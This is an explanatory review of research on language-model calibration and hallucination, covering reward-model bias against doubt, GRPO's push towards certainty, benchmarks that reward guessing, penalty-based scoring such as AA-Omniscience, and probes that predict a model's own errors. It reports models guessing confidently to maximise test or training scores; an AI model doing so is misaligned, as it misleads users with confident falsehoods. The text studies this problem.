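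Reward models may have learned to penalize doubt from people. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave an average score of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements with added certainty and −1.86 to statements with added doubt. Human annotators showed no preference for certainty, but they did choose against doubt. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that all the newer reward models it tested still preferred a direct wrong answer to an uncertain one, and that their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained some uncertainty.

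A reward model's bias towards confident wording can't explain what happened to Qwen3-8B, because RLVR uses a checker instead of a reward model. The narrowing of outputs is the more likely cause. Huang and colleagues found signs of this narrowing in post-trained models. When they sampled ten new responses at a moderately random setting, the models kept repeating the same wrong answer for 68% of the confident errors. The spread of meanings across samples separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in base models (an AUROC of 0.78), but hardly at all in post-trained ones (0.51).

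### When the algorithm is to blame

A reward can also depend on the model's confidence, for instance by scoring a stated probability with log loss. Even then, calibration can depend on the training algorithm. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B this way to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. With either PPO or a similar algorithm, the model was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.04 or less. With GRPO, it was about as accurate but highly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.29.

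They traced the difference to one step. GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 60%, and the group contains one forecast of 60% and one of 70%. If the outcome happens, the higher forecast scores better by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.15. If it doesn't, the higher forecast scores worse by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29. On average, the honest forecast wins:

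0.6 × 0.15 − 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ −0.02

But dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. The higher forecast is then better 60% of the time and worse 40% of the time, by the same amount each time, so training pushes the model towards 70% and, by the same reasoning, towards certainty. When Bereket and Leskovec removed the division, ECE fell to 0.04. Removing it would not help in the A-or-B example, where the reward depends only on the answer.

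### Reasoning models that are better calibrated

Some of the most heavily post-trained models nevertheless report their confidence more accurately. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with ordinary chat versions from the same four families. Each model chose one of ten confidence bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

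On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen was better calibrated than its chat counterpart, with an ECE of 0.042 compared with 0.129, although their accuracy was nearly the same (73% and 72%). To find out why, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and asked the model to finish from the edited version.

| Reasoning the model could see | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 72.7% | 0.042 |
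| Without the passage assessing its confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 |

So the model's stated confidence seems to depend on the doubts and rival answers in its own text. Ordinary chat models also became better calibrated when the researchers showed them three examples of such reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 without further training.

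Yoon and colleagues measured stated confidence, while most of the evidence that rewards cause overconfidence concerns token probabilities or repeated samples. This difference makes their results easier to reconcile with the rest, because the two kinds of confidence can diverge. A model rewarded only for correct answers can always answer A and still write "I'm 60% sure", because the percentage doesn't affect its reward. If A is right 60% of the time, the model's stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence measured by repeated sampling is 100%.

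The comparisons also use different baselines. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with chat models, which post-training had already made overconfident, rather than with base models. Their comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1-Distill-Qwen learned by imitating the output of another model, DeepSeek-R1. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) finds that models trained with reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek-R1, state their confidence more accurately than chat models. But it also finds that imitation alone often makes calibration worse on factual questions, which conflicts with Yoon and colleagues' result for R1-Distill-Qwen.

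Longer reasoning can make a model overconfident. According to *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), deeper reasoning improves calibration as long as it makes answers more accurate. After that, confidence keeps rising, even on questions the model still gets wrong. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident when judging how certain experts were about claims on climate and health. Reasoning would have added few new facts there, and letting the models search for evidence worked much better.

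The Qwen3-8B experiment shows why a single score can be misleading. Ma and colleagues also asked that model to state its confidence, and the ECE of its statements fell from 0.435 to 0.372 after RLVR. But accuracy rose by 11 points, more than ECE fell, and AUROC dropped from 0.609 to 0.532. After training, the model's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy on average but almost useless for identifying which answers were wrong.

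How well a model's confidence predicts its accuracy also depends on when confidence is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems with different methods and measured how concentrated their token probabilities were. Before any reasoning, the copy trained with reinforcement learning tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to fail, with an AUROC of 0.320 against 0.594 for the original model. After reasoning, its confidence was informative. Voting among only the most confident tenth of its solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, while the same filter lowered the accuracy of the copy trained on worked solutions from 59.8% to 54.4%.

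## Why do models guess when they could say they do not know?

Training on rewards pushes a model towards its most likely answer, but this doesn't explain why the model answers when even that answer is probably wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

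Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace hallucinations to two causes. Learning to predict text produces them even when the text contains no errors, and the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing, so hallucinations are hard to remove later.

### From writing statements to judging them

The argument about prediction starts by comparing two tasks, writing true statements and recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half drawn from error-free training text and half picked at random from all the plausible false statements. Anyone can use a language model to sort this pile. If |E| is the number of plausible false statements, label a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any model,

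error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

- The error rate is the probability that a statement the model writes is false.
- The sorting error is the share of the pile that gets the wrong label.
- |V| is the number of plausible valid statements, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many ways to be wrong and few to be right.
- δ is the difference between how often the model's own statements exceed the threshold and how often the training statements do.

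The proof handles the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. A false statement labelled valid has a probability above 1/|E| but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there. For true statements labelled invalid, suppose that 30% of the training text falls below the threshold. Then 30% of the model's output, give or take δ, must also fall below it. Valid statements below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, so the rest of the output below the threshold must be false.

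Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training data, and text about birthdays always gives a date. There are 364 false answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so every date gets the label "invalid". That label is wrong for the true half of the pile, so the sorting error is ½. The model gives no answer a probability above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

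The bound is informative for base models because log loss keeps δ small. If δ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss, which is the same argument Nakkiran and colleagues gave for calibration.

### Why facts seen once set a floor

To apply the bound, we need to know how many facts never appear in a model's training data. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the number of facts that appear exactly once.

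Suppose the training text contains 100 statements of people's birthdays, and 20 of them concern people mentioned only once. A statement picked at random then has a 20% chance of being about someone who appears nowhere in the other 99. By the same reasoning, about 20% of new statements from the same source will concern people who don't appear in the training text. Even a model that has memorised every birthday in the text has no information about theirs. If it supplies a date for these people as often as the text does, nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

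Kalai and colleagues therefore expect that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model will hallucinate on at least 20% of them. Their theorem has some correction terms. With N training examples, of which a share s are facts that appear once, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If δ is zero, a 20% share guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and 18% with a hundred million. A calibrated model can come close to this floor. If it memorised every fact in its training examples and guessed evenly among the dates for everyone else, its error rate would be at most about s.

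The share is a percentage of statements, not people. If 20 people appear once and ten others appear eight times each, two thirds of the people appear only once, but the floor is still 20% because they account for 20 of the 100 statements. The theorem also explains why models rarely get national capitals wrong, since almost every capital appears many times.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text would lower the minimum error rate, but not to zero. A base model learns how often writers say they don't know, which depends on what the writers know, not on what the model knows. Someone writing an obituary usually knows the person's birthday, so the model learns to state a birthday even when it hasn't seen the correct one.

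### How far the assumptions hold

Real training text contains errors, which should only increase the model's own errors. The theorem also assumes that people ask about the same things as the training text discusses, in the same proportions. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails. But the model could also make fewer errors if most users asked about famous people.

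A stronger assumption is that the answers are random and unrelated to each other. Birthdays come close to this, but many facts can be guessed from clues. A surname, for instance, is a clue to where a person's family comes from. A model that could use such clues might have an error rate below the floor.

The floor also excludes errors with other causes. Invented references are a well-known kind of hallucination, even though most publications are mentioned many times, on authors' web pages and in other people's citations. Kalai and colleagues suspect that neural networks are poor at storing lists of publications. Their clearer example is letter counting. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains 2 or 3 Ds, probably because it processes tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

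In the follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

### Calibrated and still wrong

A base model that gives each possible birthday a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated. Yet almost every date it writes is false, because it has to pick one when generating text, and the reader sees no sign of the other 364. Asking several times would reveal the uncertainty, as it did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates. A hallucination may therefore be a random draw from a distribution that accurately represents the model's ignorance, so it does not prove that the model is overconfident.

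The theorem also does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. A more useful model could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do arithmetic with a calculator and decline everything else. Such a model would not have a small δ. For example, if the training text always supplies a date and the model always abstains, δ is 1, the largest possible value.

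For this reason they write that models that don't err must be miscalibrated, meaning that their output no longer matches the training text. Such models can still be calibrated in the usual sense, which is that their confidence matches their accuracy. An example is a model that names capitals with 100% confidence, is always right about them and declines all questions about birthdays.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that every model must hallucinate. One of their proofs uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will ever finish running. No algorithm can solve it for all programs, so a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong on infinitely many. The proof allows only those two answers. A model could avoid making a false statement by saying "I don't know", but Mohsin and colleagues count that as a failure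 too, since it leaves the question unanswered. Their result shows that no model can answer everything correctly, which is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' claim that a model can avoid falsehoods by leaving some questions unanswered.

### Why any guess pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than abstaining. The usual reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the same structure, so the incentive to guess can act directly during training as well as when developers choose between models by test score.

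Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses to real users, and its instructions may lead the model to rate an abstention lower than a helpful answer with factual errors.

The 2026 paper shows the effect on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, though it made more than three times as many errors as GPT-5-mini.

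Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would receive credit. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Before this instruction, GPT-5-mini had been right on 43% of the questions it answered. The extra answers added about ten errors for every correct one, so its earlier abstentions had mostly avoided errors.

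These results show that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not that the scores caused models to guess. No one has tested this by training two otherwise identical models for leaderboards with different scoring. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but says they motivate developers to build models that guess. A developer can resist this incentive, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini while most leaderboards still ranked models by accuracy.

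### Stating the cost of an error

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. For a confidence target t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering with a probability p of being right is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 60% sure would expect to score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80% sure it would expect 0.2, so it should answer.

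| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score when 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some national exams do it. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question, and doing so in the main benchmarks instead of in separate tests for hallucination. A single model can then be best at every penalty level by adjusting how readily it answers, whereas under a hidden penalty, a cautious model and a bold one may each suit different purposes.

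Testing at many targets also brings back a familiar measure. An equivalent version of the scoring gives t points for abstaining and nothing for an error. Suppose a test repeats every question at all targets from 0 to 1, and the model answers whenever its confidence exceeds the target. Its average score is then

(1 + accuracy − Brier score)/2

so the test rewards honest confidence as a proper scoring rule does, without asking the model for a number.

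In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on four leading models of the time with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

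| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Net score | Net score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard improved every net score but lowered every accuracy score, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard helped at every penalty above zero. At zero penalty, the researchers replaced it with a procedure that chose the better of the two answers and never abstained, which also helped.

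The results at higher penalties are more relevant to overconfidence. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. When each error lost them 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### A benchmark that subtracts wrong answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that penalises errors. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and programming. Models answer without web search. Their instructions are to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. If c answers are correct, i incorrect and p partly correct, and the model abstains on a questions,

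net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The net score, first called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A model loses one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. In the table, the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and the other reported figures come from the paper. The share of wrong answers and the approximate net scores are calculated from these numbers.

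| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | Just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | About −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | About −10 |

GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy but gave wrong answers to four fifths of the questions it didn't get right. Claude 4.5 Haiku got fewer than half as many questions right but had a better net score. However, Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth with a score of 0.

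Scores have risen a great deal since then. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, the highest on both measures. The difference between the two figures is the share of all questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. So even the most accurate model gave wrong answers to more than half of the 21% of questions it didn't get right (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding).

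Models have improved their net scores partly by answering more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's record score in June 2026 to accuracy rather than to a low hallucination rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, the later Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

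Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. OpenAI offers a reason why small models can do well here. A model that has learned no Māori can simply decline questions in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate its confidence.

A high hallucination rate doesn't prove overconfidence, though. Suppose a model is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, and 80 are right. If a right answer gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, the model should answer every question, for a net score of 60. It is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100%, because it never said it didn't know on the 20 questions it got wrong. Fable 5.2 was right on about 87% of the questions it answered, if we ignore partly correct answers. The benchmark doesn't measure how sure it was of those answers, so we can't tell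 from this whether it was overconfident.

AA-Omniscience, which penalises errors, has at least entered a mainstream ranking, as Kalai and colleagues wanted for such tests. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added it to version 4.0 of its main index of model ability and dropped MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test scored only on accuracy. AA-Omniscience is now one of nine tests in the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

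### Reporting calibration next to accuracy

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) proposes publishing a calibration score beside each existing score. It reviews technical reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as an illustration rather than a full survey. All of the reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. GPT-4's report had included calibration and documented the damage from post-training, but later releases dropped the practice.

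The change would take little extra work for many existing tests. A calibration score requires only a confidence level for each answer and a record of whether the answer was right, and benchmarks in mathematics, programming and short factual questions already mark answers right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want leaderboards to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat a missing calibration score as a flaw in the method. For long, open-ended answers, however, researchers have not yet agreed on what counts as correct or how to measure confidence.

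The prominent benchmark Humanity's Last Exam already reports calibration error, which was above 70% for most models when Kalai and colleagues reviewed it in 2025. They object that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that gave only false answers, each with 0% confidence, would have no calibration error, while one that gave only true answers with 0% confidence would have the maximum. Reporting calibration error separately also keeps the ranking by accuracy, which rewards guessing. But error penalties with a single confidence target treat an answer given with 76% confidence the same as one given with 99%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider the two proposals compatible.

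## Can models recognise their own errors?

Penalties for wrong answers help only if a model has some signal of which answers are likely to be wrong. Most models do, and training can strengthen it. But the signal largely reflects how consistently the model gives the same answer, so it is least useful for mistakes the model makes every time.

### Wavering errors and repeated errors

Suppose a model answers 100 questions several times each. On 80 of them it always gives the same answer, which is right for 70 and wrong for ten. On the other 20 its answers vary, and its final answer is right half the time. If it reports 87.5% confidence on the 80 questions and 50% on the 20, it is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence also discriminates somewhat between right and wrong answers (AUROC 0.69), because errors are more common when its answers vary. But its confidence doesn't distinguish the ten consistent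 errors from the 70 consistent correct answers, because it is 87.5% for all of them.

Detecting repeated errors is therefore a separate ability from calibration, and a model that lacks it can still discriminate somewhat between its right and wrong answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors, but repeated errors stay as frequent or become more so. All four types of detection method in the study performed poorly on repeated errors.

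### Eleven models on six tests

Michael and colleagues measured average calibration in a preregistered study, committing to their main analyses in advance. They published it in May 2026, but the 11 models they tested date from 2024 and 2025. These models include GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind the leading models of late 2026.

Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%. This gap depends heavily on the mix of questions. On logic problems from the LSAT, a law school entrance test, accuracy averaged 58.6% and the models tended to be overconfident. On science trivia and SAT reading questions, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. The LSAT result covers 86 of the original 230 problems because the researchers kept only those that every model had answered in a usable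 form.

One dataset, HaluEval, tested whether models could recognise false answers. About half of the answers it supplied were deliberately false, and the models had to state how likely each answer was to be right. They accepted too many of the false ones. This is evidence that models are poor at detecting errors, but the errors were not their own, and models tend to trust their own answers even more.

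### LifeEval and the hard-easy effect

Question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed a test, LifeEval, that varies difficulty alone. A model learns a person's sex and the age they have already reached, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. For a guess k and a margin of r years,

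P(success) = Σ Sᵢqᵢ, for ages i from k − r to k + r

where Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i and qᵢ is the chance that someone of that age and sex dies before the next birthday.

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have documented this pattern in people since the 1970s. They call it the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence is greatest on hard questions and changes to underconfidence on easy ones.

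Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, regression to the mean. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it varies less than accuracy does. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, but its confidence moves only half as far from the 60% average as its accuracy does. It will report 75% confidence on the easy questions, which is 15 points too low, and 45% on the hard ones, which is 15 points too high. The same model would therefore appear overconfident on a test of only hard questions and underconfident on a test of only easy ones.

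A hard-easy effect can appear even in a perfectly calibrated model if the model cannot distinguish hard questions from easy ones. That explanation doesn't apply to LifeEval, because the margin is part of the question. From the narrowest margin to the widest, the true probability of success rose by 82 percentage points, but confidence rose by only 46.

Regression to the mean can't explain all of the overconfidence, since noise pulls confidence towards an average without raising that average. On LifeEval, the chat models' confidence averaged 66.5%, while their probability of success averaged 52.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that models, like people, may also lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing.

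### Reasoning models and chat models

The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the other six. The last column of the table shows how steeply overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope near 0 means that confidence fell about as much as the chance of success did, and a slope near 1 means that confidence hardly fell.

| Model | Type | Chance of success | Confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
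|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |
| Average of five | Reasoning | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
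| Average of six | Chat | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.73 |

The reasoning models and chat models guessed almost equally well, and both came close to the best possible average of 56.8%. But the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Chat models also rounded more, with multiples of five making up 91% of their percentages, compared with 61% for the reasoning models.

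The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the chat group includes older and smaller models and both groups were prompted to reason step by step. LifeEval also tests something narrower than self-knowledge, since a model that has learned the life tables can calculate the right confidence from them without any information about its own mistakes.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, gives less help of this kind because the wording of a question does not indicate how difficult it is. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, last updated in September 2026, lists accuracy alongside calibration error based on stated confidence. This root-mean-square error is calculated by squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaging the squares and taking the square root, so large gaps count for more than they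 do in ECE.

When the exam first appeared, every model had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80%. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that those two reasoning models had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors. Calibration errors have since fallen further, but part of that fall follows automatically from higher accuracy. A model that is certain of every answer has a calibration error of roughly 100% minus its accuracy, so its maximum possible overall overconfidence falls as its accuracy rises. The last column of the table gives this maximum for four models from 2026.

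| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if certain of every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was barely better calibrated than a model that claimed certainty every time would have been. GPT-5.4 Pro had similar accuracy and a much lower calibration error. The second-ranked model on the leaderboard had an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20%, the lowest listed. High overconfidence is therefore not inevitable on questions this hard. All four models in the table are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the figures don't show how well the strongest current models are calibrated.

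The exam's design also exaggerates overconfidence. Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models had answered it incorrectly or, for multiple choice, had done no better than chance. Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 candidate questions with 80% confidence and gets 20 wrong. On an exam made up of those 20, it would show 80% confidence and 0% accuracy. Models released later were not used to select the questions, but part of the bias remains if they make some of the same errors as earlier models. Mistakes in the answer key also exaggerate overconfidence, because they cause confident correct answers to be marked wrong. Scale Labs reports that the exam's organisers have spent the past year correcting and replacing questions.

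### Training models to predict their own accuracy

A model may have a useful internal signal of whether its answers are right even when its stated confidence is poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found evidence of such signals in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they showed that larger models were well calibrated when evaluating their own answers, and that several models could learn to predict whether they knew the answer to a question.

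Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what models learn from this kind of training. They used ten open models, each small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which they called its accuracy.

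They then trained a copy of each model to predict that accuracy before seeing any answer. The copy had small adjustable add-ons and a probe, a simple formula that turned its internal activity into a number between 0 and 1. Training reduced the squared difference between this number and the recorded accuracy. It also left the copy unable to answer questions, so the copy only monitored the original. The test questions covered topics absent from training, such as ophthalmology or philosophy.

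Before training, the percentages that the models wrote were almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, and every model improved on every dataset. Training may not account for the whole improvement, because the first figure comes from written percentages and the second from a probe. A correlation of 0.73 also leaves about half of the variation in accuracy on unfamiliar topics unexplained.

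### Why the monitors missed repeated errors

On the medical questions, one model's monitor gave high predictions for many questions on which the original model almost always chose the same wrong option. Its predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Yax and colleagues define consistency, for a question with M options, as

consistency = 1 − H/ln M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options. It is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. The formula ignores which option is correct, as these examples with four options show.

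| Probabilities | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 97% on a wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| 25% on each option | 0 | 0.25 |

This monitor's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although the true accuracy was often lower.

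The training loss helps to explain this. If a monitor's only information is that an answer is consistent, and 90% of consistent answers are right, it minimises its squared error by predicting 90% for all of them, including the wrong ones. For a competent model, consistency predicts accuracy well on average, so a monitor can lower its loss a lot by learning to estimate consistency. But it needs other information to give a consistent answer a low probability of being right.

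Training questions can supply that information for similar material. On arithmetic, the same model's monitor made predictions that correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The test problems came from a different category than the training problems but closely resembled them, so the monitor could use what it had learned about which sums the model tended to get wrong. When the researchers gave arithmetic-trained monitors scientific or medical questions, the predictions again followed consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training material, the closer the prediction was to consistency rather than accuracy. This relationship was moderate (a correlation of 0.49) and relied on a single measure of distance.

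A probe halfway through the network could still track consistency, while the ability to track accuracy largely disappeared, so the monitors weren't simply reading consistency off the final output. Consistency also appeared earlier in training. Yax and colleagues argue that consistency generalises because a model has direct access only to what it has learned, not to the truth, and it may have learned a common falsehood as firmly as a fact.

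They also suggest a more fundamental limit, which is that a system may not have enough memory to describe its own limits completely. If it has n bits and uses m of them for knowledge, only n − m are left to describe the limits of all n. At most, this argument rules out perfect self-description. The system could still store a useful warning, such as "wrong on 40% of ophthalmology questions", which takes very little memory.

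The researchers tested small models, which they had compressed further, on multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning. Larger models that can reconsider an answer may catch some errors that these monitors missed. A second model can also help, because repeated errors often differ between models. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that adding evidence from another model's internal activity significantly improved error detection in all three model families tested.

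### Does this amount to self-knowledge?

A model doesn't need special access to itself to predict its own errors. A teacher who has seen a pupil's past papers can often predict which questions the pupil will get wrong. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore proposes the stricter standard that a model should report on its own internal state better than another model could with the same external information.

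*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) applies a similar test to correctness. The researchers trained two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to judge whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions were right. The two were about equally good at judging Qwen's answers, and also at judging Llama's. The study concludes that models have little special ability to judge their own correctness.

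This is compatible with a monitor that measures a model's internal consistency. Questions that make one model uncertain probably make others uncertain too, so a second model's uncertainty can be nearly as informative about the first model's errors as the first model's own. The signal would then reflect the difficulty of the question as much as the state of the model.

There is better evidence that models know things about their own behaviour that other models don't. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The advantage appeared in every model family tested, including one that doesn't write out its reasoning first. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a study by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour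 better than other models did, even when the other models had been trained on records of that behaviour.

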